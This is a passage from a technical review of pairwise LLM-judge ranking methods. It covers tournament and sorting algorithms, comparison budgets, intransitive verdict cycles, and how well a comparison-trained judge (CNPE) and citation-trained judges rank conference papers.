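The program first arranges the *N* candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours, showing it first once and second once. The *k* candidates with the best results become the pivots. The judge then compares every other candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with one another. The candidate with the highest average preference across all its comparisons wins. The total number of comparisons is:

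*N* + *k*(*N* − *k*) + *k*(*k* − 1)/2

With 20 candidates and two pivots, this takes 20 + 36 + 1 = 57 comparisons, compared with 190 for all pairs. A strong candidate with strong neighbours in the ring may not become a pivot, but it can still win because it is later compared with every pivot. Kwok and colleagues tested the method on tasks with 20 attempted solutions each and found that accuracy rose with the number of pivots.

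The saving disappears when there are few candidates. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, used the pivot tournament as a baseline with five candidates per programming problem and two pivots. The formula gives 12 comparisons, although five candidates form only 10 pairs, because some pairs from the ring come up again. They also point out that the formula counts comparisons, not model calls. Their baseline evaluates each pair four times on each of three criteria, for 144 evaluations in total.

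When even fewer comparisons are available, the program has to choose its pairs more carefully. *PARWiS* (2026) tests ways to find the best item with only two to four comparisons per item. The PARWiS method first builds a rough ranking, using one comparison fewer than the number of items. It then uses the remaining comparisons on the pairs most likely to disrupt that ranking.

### Ranking the top ten search results

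Search results need to be in the right order on the first page, but their order hardly matters after that. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to find and order the ten best of 100 documents from a keyword search. The judge was Flan-T5-XL, a small and fairly old language model.

They compared sorting algorithms against an active ranker, which chooses each comparison based on earlier verdicts. It holds small tournaments to find the likely leaders, then repeatedly removes the best remaining document, so it makes few comparisons involving documents near the bottom. The table shows NDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top, on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge saw each pair once, in random order. The keyword search alone scores 49.3.

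| Method | 100 calls | 200 calls | 300 calls | 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 55.9 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 65.4 |
| Quicksort | 54.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 63.8 |
| Heapsort | 6.6 | 50.2 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Active ranker | 61.4 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 68.0 |

The active ranker is clearly best with 100 or 200 calls, but heapsort overtakes it at 300. Stopping heapsort early leaves the list scrambled, and the results are terrible, because it rearranges the whole list before it starts to pick out the best documents.

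Asking for every verdict in both orders doubled the number of calls per pair and made the active ranker perform worse. With 100 calls, the active ranker scored 30.1 against quicksort's 55.9 because it couldn't finish its early tournaments. It led from 200 to 450 calls, and at 300 it scored 66.1 against 56.4 for the best sorting method. Swapping the documents reversed 20.6% of the judge's preferences, but a single call in random order still let the active ranker reach its best score with 250 calls instead of 450. Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues recommend active ranking for moderate call budgets and sorting for very small or large ones.

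The advantage also depends on the starting order. Across seven collections, the active ranker averaged 56.8 with 232 calls per search, the same as quicksort with 1,669. Bubble sort averaged 60.4 with 941 calls. More than half of its lead came from one collection, Touché, where the keyword order was already better than the judge's. Bubble sort changes the starting order only gradually, so it kept more of the keyword order. A batch of conference papers has no such starting order unless the organisers already have review scores.

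### Ranking a whole collection

To rank a whole collection, a program has to settle comparisons throughout the list. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) combines sorting with a statistical test to rank language models. People vote on which of two models answered a prompt better. A sorting algorithm chooses the next two models to compare, and the program collects votes until one is clearly ahead.

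The test works like a series of bets. The program starts with a separate stake of 1 on each model being better. If the program is set for a 75% win rate and draws prompts in their normal proportions, each vote for a model multiplies that model's stake by 1.5, and each vote against it multiplies the stake by 0.5. Voting stops when either stake reaches 20, which limits the chance of naming the wrong model to 5%. This takes about 23 votes if one model wins 75% of votes, and about 600 if it wins 55% and the program is set for that rate.

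Close pairs therefore take a great many comparisons to settle, but getting them wrong does little harm to the ranking. The program accepts a higher risk of error on these pairs than on pairs that take few comparisons. It also has a language model predict which prompts are most likely to show a difference between the two models.

The table compares quicksort using this test, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes, and an older active ranker that tracks each model's overall win rate. Agreement is the average share of votes that match the ranking, and a random order would score 50%.

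| Dataset | Models | Bradley–Terry, all votes | Quicksort with test | Votes used | Older active ranker | Votes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 62.6% | 61.0% | 9.7% | 59.8% | 72.9% |
| PPE | 19 | 59.8% | 59.3% | 21.8% | 57.4% | 51.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 75.0% | 74.7% | 6.8% | 65.4% | 64.8% |

Quicksort with the test came within 1.6 points of the full-data ranking on every dataset. The older active ranker used several times as many votes and did worst, so choosing pairs adaptively doesn't guarantee an efficient ranking.

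These savings don't carry over directly to CNPE. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues can ask another person about another prompt, so each vote adds new evidence about the two models. For any two papers, CNPE has only one pair of abstracts and one judge, which is likely to repeat its mistakes if asked again. Sorting is also sensitive to wrong verdicts. If one puts a paper in the wrong half of the list early in quicksort, later steps never compare it with papers in the other half. When a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to 32 verdicts, the correct ones can outweigh a few wrong ones.

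A conference mainly needs to know which papers lie above the acceptance line, so identifying a single winner or the exact order of the weakest papers hardly matters. With CNPE's budget, organisers could give every paper 10 random comparisons, then spend the remaining 6,900 or so comparing the 200 papers nearest the line with each other. Each of those 200 would have about 79 comparisons in total, reducing the standard error of its score from 0.35 to about 0.23. However, the first 10 comparisons could misplace some papers too badly for them to reach the second stage.

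### What CNPE's comparisons cost

Zheng and colleagues estimate that CNPE processes 1.53 times as many tokens as DeepReview-14B but needs 7.4% of the computation. DeepReview reads the full text of each paper and writes a long review, using about 22,974 tokens per paper, while a CNPE comparison uses about 1,112.

The estimate assumes that the computation needed for an answer grows with the square of its length, which makes the amount needed for DeepReview's long texts look extremely large. The squared part comes from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. At these lengths, however, most of the computation comes from multiplying each token's numbers by the model's parameters, and that part grows in proportion to length. The estimate also leaves out model size, although DeepReview has 14 billion parameters and CNPE has 7 billion.

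The formula also uses 5% of *n*<sup>2</sup>, or 20,098 comparisons, although 5% of the distinct pairs is only 10,033. The larger number would be right if the judge saw each pair in both orders. The table gives CNPE's cost as a multiple of DeepReview's.

| Measure of cost | 20,098 comparisons | 10,033 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.53 | 0.77 |
| Square of length, ignoring model size | 0.074 | 0.037 |
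| Tokens × parameters | 0.77 | 0.38 |

CNPE therefore probably uses less computation than DeepReview, by a factor of about 2.6 rather than 13 if it judges each pair once. Attention adds computation for long texts, perhaps a third to DeepReview's total and almost nothing to CNPE's, which would lower the ratio of CNPE's computation to DeepReview's from 0.38 to about 0.3. CNPE also generates fewer tokens, about 3.4 million against 7.8 million, and generating tokens is slower than reading them because a model has to produce them one at a time.

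The advantage disappears for larger conferences if CNPE keeps comparing 5% of all pairs, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of papers. Measured by tokens times parameters, the two would use the same amount of compute at about 1,650 papers. For 10,000 papers, 5% of the pairs would be 2.5 million comparisons, or 500 per paper. Keeping to 32 comparisons per paper would require only 160,000 in total.

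## What if the verdicts contradict each other?

A judge may prefer paper A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking satisfies all three verdicts, so every ranking method has to override at least one. In most tests, language models contradict themselves like this on only a few percent of triples, which does little harm to the overall order. Contradictions are a bigger problem when they come from conflicting standards of quality, because collecting more verdicts doesn't remove them.

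### How cycles arise

Random error can produce a cycle. Suppose A is really better than B, B is better than C, and each verdict is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A cycle appears if the verdict on A and C is the only wrong one, with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), or the only right one, with probability *p*(1 − *p*)². Together:

P(cycle) = *p*(1 − *p*)

The chance that verdicts on three items form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) is 9% for a judge that is right 90% of the time, 23% for one that is right 65% of the time, and 25% for coin flips. Even coin flips order three items consistently three times out of four. A judge that always prefers the longer abstract produces no cycles, but its verdicts can still be wrong.

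A judge can also contradict itself without making any mistakes, if it weighs several criteria. Suppose three papers rank as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Methodology | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. Condorcet described it formally in 1785 as a paradox of voting, with voters in place of criteria.

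Repeating the comparisons helps tell the two causes apart. If the errors are random and the judge is right more often than not, the majority verdict on each pair will eventually be right and the cycle will disappear. But if the judge picks one of the three criteria at random each time, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A two times out of three, so repetition only makes the cycle clearer. With only one verdict per pair, this judge would produce a cycle a third of the time, more often than a judge that flipped coins.

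### Counting circular triads

In 1940 Kendall and Babington Smith proposed measuring a judge's consistency by counting circular triads, which are cycles of three items. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply this measure to language models. If a judge has compared every pair among *n* items, and item *i* won s<sub>i</sub> times, the number of circular triads is:

T = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub> − 1)/2

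The first term counts all the triples. A triple without a cycle contains one item that beat the other two, and an item with s<sub>i</sub> wins beat both others in s<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub> − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting these leaves the cycles.

The coefficient of consistency is ζ = 1 − T/T<sub>max</sub>. The largest possible number of cycles, T<sub>max</sub>, is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 if *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 if it is even. The table starts with five items in a perfect order, A to E, and reverses one verdict.

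| Reversed verdict | Wins for A, B, C, D, E | Circular triads | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A and B | 3, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A and C | 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A and E | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.4 |

If all the verdicts fit one ranking, reversing the verdict on two items creates one three-item cycle for each item ranked between them. Reversing the verdict on two neighbours creates no cycles, so counting cycles can miss that error.

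For large collections, ζ is roughly 1 minus four times the share of triples that are cycles, which puts ζ near 0 when the verdicts are coin flips. With five items, coin-flip verdicts average 0.5, so ζ values from collections of very different sizes aren't comparable.

### How often language models produce cycles

Pokharel and colleagues asked three small models which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which CNPE also starts from. They ranked each collection of households or patients twice, using a different random 40% of the pairs each time. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

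| Collection | ζ: Llama | ζ: DeepSeek | ζ: Qwen | Tau: Llama | Tau: DeepSeek | Tau: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 698 families | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 561 young people | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 500 patients | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Across all four collections, including the single adults, ζ ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so about 2% to 5% of triples were cycles. Llama was always the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings were always the most stable between runs. Qwen's lead was clear only for the families, and was about 0.001 for the young people and the patients. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that developers should measure both consistency and stability.

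The share of cycles also stayed constant when the researchers looked at random subsets of each collection. This would happen on average with any set of verdicts, because three random items from a random subset are also three random items from the whole collection. The researchers instead take it as a departure from the Bradley–Terry model, because in their version of the model the share falls as the collection grows. Since subsets give the same share on average, it can be estimated from a small sample. Comparing every pair among 30 random papers takes 435 comparisons, about 4% of CNPE's total, and covers 4,060 triples.

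Contradictions are more common among items of similar quality. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two models judge answers from three chatbots to the same instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced a contradiction when the chatbots differed clearly in quality, and 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were contradictory on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of the gap in quality, almost as often as random verdicts would be. Position bias caused many of the contradictions, but GPT-4-Turbo still produced some when changing the order of the answers changed none of its verdicts.

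These contradictions largely cancelled out when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, and they found no cycles among 20 chatbots. A ranking of papers has no such set of instructions to average over.

A low overall rate of cycles can hide a few very inconsistent cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. For fluency, up to 67% of documents did. The gap is unsurprising because eight summaries form 56 triples. If each triple independently had a 1% chance of being a cycle, 43% of documents would have at least one. But in the worst case, 17 of a document's 56 triples were cycles, slightly more than coin flips would produce on average.

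### Noise or several opinions?

Researchers disagree about whether to remove cycles as errors or treat them as evidence of conflicting preferences. *Voting with the Graph* takes the first view. It reports that 5.0% of groups of four chatbot answers contained a cycle when GPT-5.2 was the judge, and 8.2% when DeepSeek-V3.2 was. If each verdict were a coin flip, 62.5% of groups would be expected to contain one.

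The argument for removing cycles is that a wrong verdict between two items far apart in the ranking tends to form cycles with verdicts on the items in between, while a correct verdict can be part of a cycle only if another verdict is wrong. The method therefore finds an order that contradicts few verdicts, then drops those verdicts. In simulations with 8 to 12 items, 85% of the dropped verdicts were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulations assumed a single true ranking and independent errors, so they show only that the method works if cycles come from random errors.

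A test on real verdicts gave weaker support. The researchers used the remaining verdicts to train a chatbot, which scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. Training on simple win rates and resolving the cycles at random each gave 51.6%. Scores varied by about a point between training runs, so five runs per method are too few to be sure of the difference. The researchers also acknowledge that the method may discard valid preferences when the judge weighs several qualities.

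Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, go further and discard whole prompts. They reword each prompt several times, compare chatbots on every version, and drop the versions that produce too many cycles, because they worry that fitting a single set of scores to cyclic verdicts can distort the ranking. But if the cycles reflect conflicting standards, this removes the prompts where the conflict matters most.

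Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain the contradictions. Seven models repeatedly compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. If each item has one score and the noise is the same for all items, A must beat C at least 70% of the time.

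The models broke this condition more than a single noisy ranking would predict, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the items fixed. The excess was only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, but 9 points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas.

The researchers then fitted a model with several hidden rankings. For each verdict, it picks ranking *k* with probability π<sub>k</sub> and compares the items' scores in that ranking:

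P(*i* beats *j*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> [α<sub>k</sub>/2 + (1 − α<sub>k</sub>) σ(θ<sub>ik</sub> − θ<sub>jk</sub>)]

Here θ<sub>ik</sub> is item *i*'s latent score in ranking *k*, and α<sub>k</sub> is the chance of ignoring the scores and choosing at random. This model usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

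Some of the hidden rankings look like coherent opinions. In human answers to the moral dilemmas, a ranking that favors children and pregnant women had a weight of 59%, one that favors doctors and executives had 26%, and a third had 15%. Other hidden rankings seem to come from confusion about particular facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. A second hidden ranking of papers could therefore reflect a different standard of quality or a misunderstanding of a few abstracts.

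The mixture doesn't explain every contradiction either. In 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, it needed essentially one ranking, including for OLMo 3 on half-lives, where the excess was 7.7 points. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across items. A single ranking could also break the condition if the judge were much less certain about some items than others. Their results are good evidence against simple, uniform noise but weaker evidence for a particular number of rankings.

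### Which errors damage a ranking

Wrong verdicts do more harm when the two items are far apart in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) explains this using the Bradley–Terry model. If two items' latent scores differ by 0.1, the better one is only 1.1 times as likely to win as the worse one, so a reversed verdict is not surprising. If they differ by 3, the better one is 20 times as likely to win, and a reversed verdict suggests that the judge made a real mistake.

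Each wrong verdict gives the worse paper a win that should have gone to the better one. When two papers are close in quality, each should win about half the time, and chance wins tend to cancel out. Errors between papers far apart in quality all favour the weaker one, which pulls the scores of good and bad papers closer together. Ordinary random variation then moves papers further from their correct ranks.

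Brocai and Becker tested this with six models on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often its two verdicts agreed, for all pairs and for the quarters of pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in the human scores. The last column is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking and the teachers'.

| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter | Rho |
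|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on 78% of pairs, yet its ranking was almost as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which changed its verdict on 22%. Gemma-3-12B produced the best ranking even though four other judges were more consistent overall.

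The researchers repeated the test on 200 student essays. Across all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs, and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. The last two correlations were not statistically significant. There were only six judges, each counted twice, so overall consistency may still be a useful guide, but consistency on distant pairs seems to be a much better one.

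None of the judges produced a strict cycle once the researchers treated a changed verdict as a tie. Most of the remaining contradictions were what *TrustJudge* calls equivalence contradictions, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This can be reasonable, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

Close pairs still matter at the acceptance line, where swapping two near-equal papers decides which one gets in.

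The strength of each preference also matters when a method has to break a cycle. Kemeny's rule picks an order that contradicts as few verdicts as possible, but *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) shows that this order may not be the most likely one. In a scaled-down version of the paper's example with four items, C beats A 92% of the time, B beats C 62% of the time, and D beats C 65% of the time. The order A, B, D, C contradicts only the preference for C over A. The order C, A, B, D contradicts the preferences for B and D over C, but it is more likely overall because both preferences are weak.

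### What to report with a ranking

Developers can show how certain each paper's position is by giving a range of plausible positions. This is more informative than the measure Liu and colleagues use, which is how much more likely the best ranking is than the runner-up. In a long list, the difference between those two rankings will usually be very small. For example, if the latent scores of 634 papers are spread evenly over a range of 6, neighbours differ by about 0.01, and swapping two neighbours makes the ranking only about 1% less likely.

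They can also report groups of papers that the verdicts don't separate. At CNPE's rate of comparison, the difference between the latent scores of two mid-ranked papers has a standard error of about 0.5, so their scores need to differ by about 1 before the order is reasonably certain. Grouping all papers connected by cycles would be less useful, because a few surprising verdicts can link the whole collection into one group.

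A cycle rate is useful alongside these figures, but developers should also report how often the judge declares a tie. *Voting with the Graph* compared several prompts for the same judge. The most accurate prompt produced cycles in 6.7% of groups and the least accurate in 2.3%, because cautious prompts lead to more ties, which leave fewer verdicts that can form cycles. Gupta and Kumar recommend showing how cycles are distributed across cases as well as the average.

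If repeated comparisons show that the cycles come from conflicting criteria, developers can rank the papers separately on each criterion. In the example with papers A, B and C, the rankings for novelty, clarity and methodology are each consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the judge combines them. Organisers could then decide openly how much each criterion should count. CNPE's prompt names five criteria, so separate rankings would take five times as many comparisons.

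Some of these rankings may be too unreliable to use. Gupta and Kumar also had their judges score the summaries from 1 to 5, then calculated a set of possible scores large enough to include the human score at least 90% of the time. On average, the set contained about three of the five scores for relevance and four for coherence. For fluency and factual consistency, it contained almost all five, so the judge's score provided very little information. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so any judge would have had little difference to detect.

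## How well do trained comparison judges rank scientific papers?

Trained comparison judges rank papers much better than chance, but are better at telling strong papers from weak ones than at ordering similar papers. On ICLR 2025, CNPE separates accepted from rejected papers better than the best model that assigns scores, though the two models' overall rankings match the reviewers' scores about equally well. Judges trained on citations get more than 80% of pairs right, but the papers in those pairs are much further apart.

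### CNPE on ICLR 2025

Zheng and colleagues ran CNPE and three kinds of competing system on the same 634 papers. AIScientist and AgentReview prompt general-purpose models to act as reviewers. SEA, CycleReviewer and DeepReview are models trained to write reviews and scores. The third kind uses comparison only in part. NAIP learns from comparisons but scores papers one at a time, and PairReview, the method from *From Replication to Redesign*, compares papers using models not trained for the task. CNPE's training papers are a subset of DeepReview's, so CNPE had no advantage from extra data.

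The table shows the best version of several of these systems. AUC is the chance that a random accepted paper ranks above a random rejected one, so guessing would give 0.50.

| System | Correct decisions | AUC | Spearman's rho | Pairwise accuracy | MAP@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNPE | 71.9% | 0.741 | 0.409 | 0.645 | 0.71 |
| DeepReview-14B | 68.5% | 0.662 | 0.401 | 0.642 | 0.15 |
| AIScientist (GPT-oss-120B) | 69.7% | 0.645 | 0.311 | 0.605 | 0.46 |
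| PairReview (GLM-4.5-Air) | 62.5% | 0.633 | 0.302 | 0.607 | 0.35 |
| CycleReviewer-8B | 66.1% | 0.653 | 0.278 | 0.596 | 0.18 |
| NAIP | 60.3% | 0.567 | 0.169 | 0.559 | 0.14 |

The share of correct decisions overstates how well these programs judge papers, because ICLR rejects most submissions. The published measures imply that 197 of the 634 papers were accepted, so a program that rejected everything would be right on 437, or 68.9%. CNPE is right on 456 and DeepReview-14B on 434. But CNPE does much better than chance at finding the accepted papers. It predicted that 199 papers would be accepted, and 109 of them were, while a random selection of 199 would include about 62 accepted papers.

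Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by 1 minus the expected agreement. CNPE's kappa is 0.35 and DeepReview-14B's is 0.25. The two human committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment had a kappa of about 0.34, so CNPE predicted ICLR's decisions roughly as well as one committee's decisions predicted the other's. The comparison is loose because a batch is easier to sort when more of its papers are obviously weak. Zheng and colleagues also write that CNPE falls short of human reviewing.

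### Where the 21.8% gain comes from

Zheng and colleagues report that CNPE improves on DeepReview-14B by an average of 21.8%. They divide DeepReview's result on each of eight measures by CNPE's and average the ratios, which gives 0.821. CNPE's average is 1 by definition, and 1/0.821 is 1.218, or 21.8% higher.

The ratio is 0.995 for pairwise accuracy and 0.98 for rho, but only 0.21 for the unstable MAP@20. Without MAP@20, the average gain is 10%. With MAP@20 included, the gain also depends on the averaging method. Dividing CNPE's results by DeepReview's and averaging those ratios would give 57%, again mostly because of MAP@20.

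The difference in rho is far smaller than its uncertainty. The difference in AUC, 0.08, is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The two results are compatible because AUC is based only on pairs with one accepted and one rejected paper, which make up 43% of all pairs. CNPE orders more of these correctly, so DeepReview must do better on pairs with the same decision. A rough calculation, which ignores ties and rejected papers that outscored accepted ones, suggests that DeepReview orders about 63% of those pairs correctly and CNPE about 57%.

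CNPE's advantage at the top of the list is probably real too, though its size is uncertain. A random order has an expected MAP@20 of about 0.14, so DeepReview's 0.15 is hardly better than chance. The measure is more stable when it covers more of the list, and CNPE still leads DeepReview by 0.57 to 0.21 over the first 50 places and by 0.55 to 0.43 over the whole list.

### Abstracts and full papers

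CNPE achieves these results from titles and abstracts alone, while DeepReview reads full papers. But the two systems also started from different models and were trained differently. Zheng and colleagues didn't train a version of their model to score abstracts individually, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from comparing papers.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much the full text helps untrained judges. With GLM-4.5-Air, rho fell from 0.30 with full papers to 0.21 with abstracts, but MAP@20 rose from 0.35 to 0.56. With Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, rho hardly changed. They found no significant difference, but their test treats the eight measures as its sample, so a fall in one can cancel a rise in another. The test therefore doesn't rule out that the overall ranking is less accurate with abstracts.

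*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* reports a small test on 100 papers. An untrained judge's choice of borderline papers overlapped with the human choice by 4 to 10 percentage points more when the judge read full papers instead of abstracts. Abstracts therefore seem to contain most, but not all, of what these judges can use.

### Five other conferences

Zheng and colleagues also applied CNPE, without retraining it, to 500 papers from each of five other 2025 conferences. For two machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, they compared the positions of accepted and rejected papers. They had no rejected papers for three language-technology conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, so they compared 250 long papers from the main programme with 250 from Findings, a separate publication for other accepted papers.

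They don't state how many of the ICML and NeurIPS papers were rejected, but their Mann–Whitney test reveals it. For this test, U is the number of pairs in which a rejected paper ranks above an accepted one. With *m* rejected and *n* accepted papers, chance alone would give an average U of *mn*/2, and Z measures the distance from that average in standard deviations:

Z = (U − *mn*/2) / √(*mn*(*m* + *n* + 1)/12)

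For ICML, U is 4,168, Z is −3.285 and *m* + *n* is 500. These figures fit 28 rejected and 472 accepted papers:

- *mn* = 28 × 472 = 13,216, so the expected U is 6,608.
- The standard deviation is √(13,216 × 501/12) = 742.8.
- Z = (4,168 − 6,608)/742.8 = −3.285.

Swapping *m* and *n* also satisfies the equation, but 28 accepted papers would be too few to make the published comparison of posters with more prominent papers possible. The same calculation gives 20 rejected papers for NeurIPS, where U is 3,272 and Z is −2.414. The AUC is 1 − U/*mn*.

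| Conference | Lower group | Higher group | Average gap in percentile rank | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 28 rejected | 472 accepted | 18.5 | 0.68 |
| NeurIPS | 20 rejected | 480 accepted | 15.9 | 0.66 |
| ACL | 250 Findings | 250 main | 5.2 | 0.55 |
| EMNLP | 250 Findings | 250 main | 11.4 | 0.61 |
| NAACL | 250 Findings | 250 main | 8.9 | 0.59 |

CNPE did better than chance at all five conferences. But only about 5% of the ICML and NeurIPS papers had been rejected, although both conferences reject most submissions. A likely reason is that conferences often publish only some of their submissions, a problem that Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) note in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*. The few rejected papers that are public may not be typical of the rest.

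Zheng and colleagues point out that the gaps between accepted and rejected papers are larger than those between Findings and main papers, as one would expect. But NeurIPS has only 20 rejected papers in the comparison, so its AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.77, a range that includes the results for all three language conferences.

For NeurIPS, the order among accepted papers is better evidence. The same method implies that 419 were posters and 61 were chosen as spotlights or talks. CNPE ranked the more prominent paper above the poster in 66% of pairs. For ICML, with 435 posters and 37 more prominent papers, the figure was 64%.

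The researchers didn't run DeepReview or any other scoring model on these five conferences, so the results show that CNPE's judgement transfers, but not that it transfers better than a scoring model's. The main reason for training on comparisons was to get better transfer.

### Scientific Judge

Tong and colleagues call their citation-trained judges Scientific Judge. The table shows how training changed the position-consistent accuracy of the largest Qwen3 version, which has 30 billion parameters.

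| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, all fields | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, all fields, trained only on computer science | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |

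GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more capable general-purpose model, scored 81.6% on the main test without special training. The trained judge ranked 11 more pairs correctly per 1,000, too small a lead to establish that it is better. The trained judge did better on mathematics and physics, while GPT-5.4 did better on computer science, scoring 87.5% to the judge's 83.5%.

Training a judge on one field helps it in others, but less than training it on all of them. The judge trained only on computer science papers improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics, while the judge trained on every field reached 81.2%. The gain on biology preprints was only nine pairs.

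The results on 2025 papers depend on the age of the original model. The 30-billion-parameter judge did as well on these papers as on older ones, but four judges built from Qwen2.5 models, released in September 2024, scored 7 to 8 percentage points lower. The 7-billion-parameter judge among them, which started from the same model as CNPE, fell from 76.6% to 68.8%. Newer models may contain more information about which topics are becoming popular. Their original training data could also have included the test papers, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, because the 30-billion-parameter judge still scored 81.4% on pairs published after its original model was released.

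A judge trained on citations learns what a field as a whole tends to value, but individual researchers can disagree with the field. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare research proposals. Two of them made opposite choices on some of the same pairs. Fan and colleagues then tried to predict each researcher's choices after seeing 15 of them. On a measure of accuracy that gives more weight to confident choices, their predictions scored 0.644 when they started from Scientific Judge's preferences and 0.693 when they started from their own model of the field's preferences. With only 70 test pairs, this difference could easily be chance.

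### Why the accuracies can't be compared

Scientific Judge's 82.7% and CNPE's 64.5% pairwise accuracy come from tests that differ in almost every respect, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Scientific Judge is the better judge.

| | Scientific Judge, main test | CNPE on ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Paper with more citations | Paper with the higher average review score |
| Pairs | Gap of at least 32 citations and 50% | All pairs, including nearly equal papers |
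| What counts as right | Correct verdict in both orders | Correct order in the final ranking |
| Score from guessing | About 25% | 50% |

The wide gaps make Scientific Judge's test easier, but requiring the judge to be right in both orders makes it harder. CNPE also corrects some of its judge's mistakes by combining many verdicts.

Even the test on ICLR review scores isn't comparable, because Tong and colleagues used only papers in the top and bottom 10% of each year's scores and left out those on which the reviewers disagreed most or were least confident. If CNPE's latent scores and the review scores follow a normal distribution, a rho of 0.41 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 64% across all papers. The same ranking would get about 87% of pairs right if each pair had one paper from the top 10% and one from the bottom 10%. A judge that gets close to 90% of these extreme pairs right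 may therefore be only modestly good at ranking all the papers at a conference.

### Predicting review scores with a simple model

Hoepner and colleagues found that even a very simple model can predict some of the difference in review scores. Their model is a small neural network that scores each paper from an embedding of its title and abstract. It is trained on pairs using the Bradley–Terry model, like a conventional reward model. The figures are the percentages of pairs the network ordered correctly.

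| Papers | Review scores | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| All conferences and workshops together | 50.6% | 60.8% |
| NeurIPS | 58.4% | 60.3% |
| ICLR | 59.4% | 64.8% |

The model was no better than guessing at review scores when the data mixed different conferences. Hoepner and colleagues suggest this is because conferences differ too much in standards and topics. CNPE's transfer results are consistent with this, because CNPE only compares papers from the same conference, whose labels share a standard. Training separate models for ICLR's most common topics didn't help.

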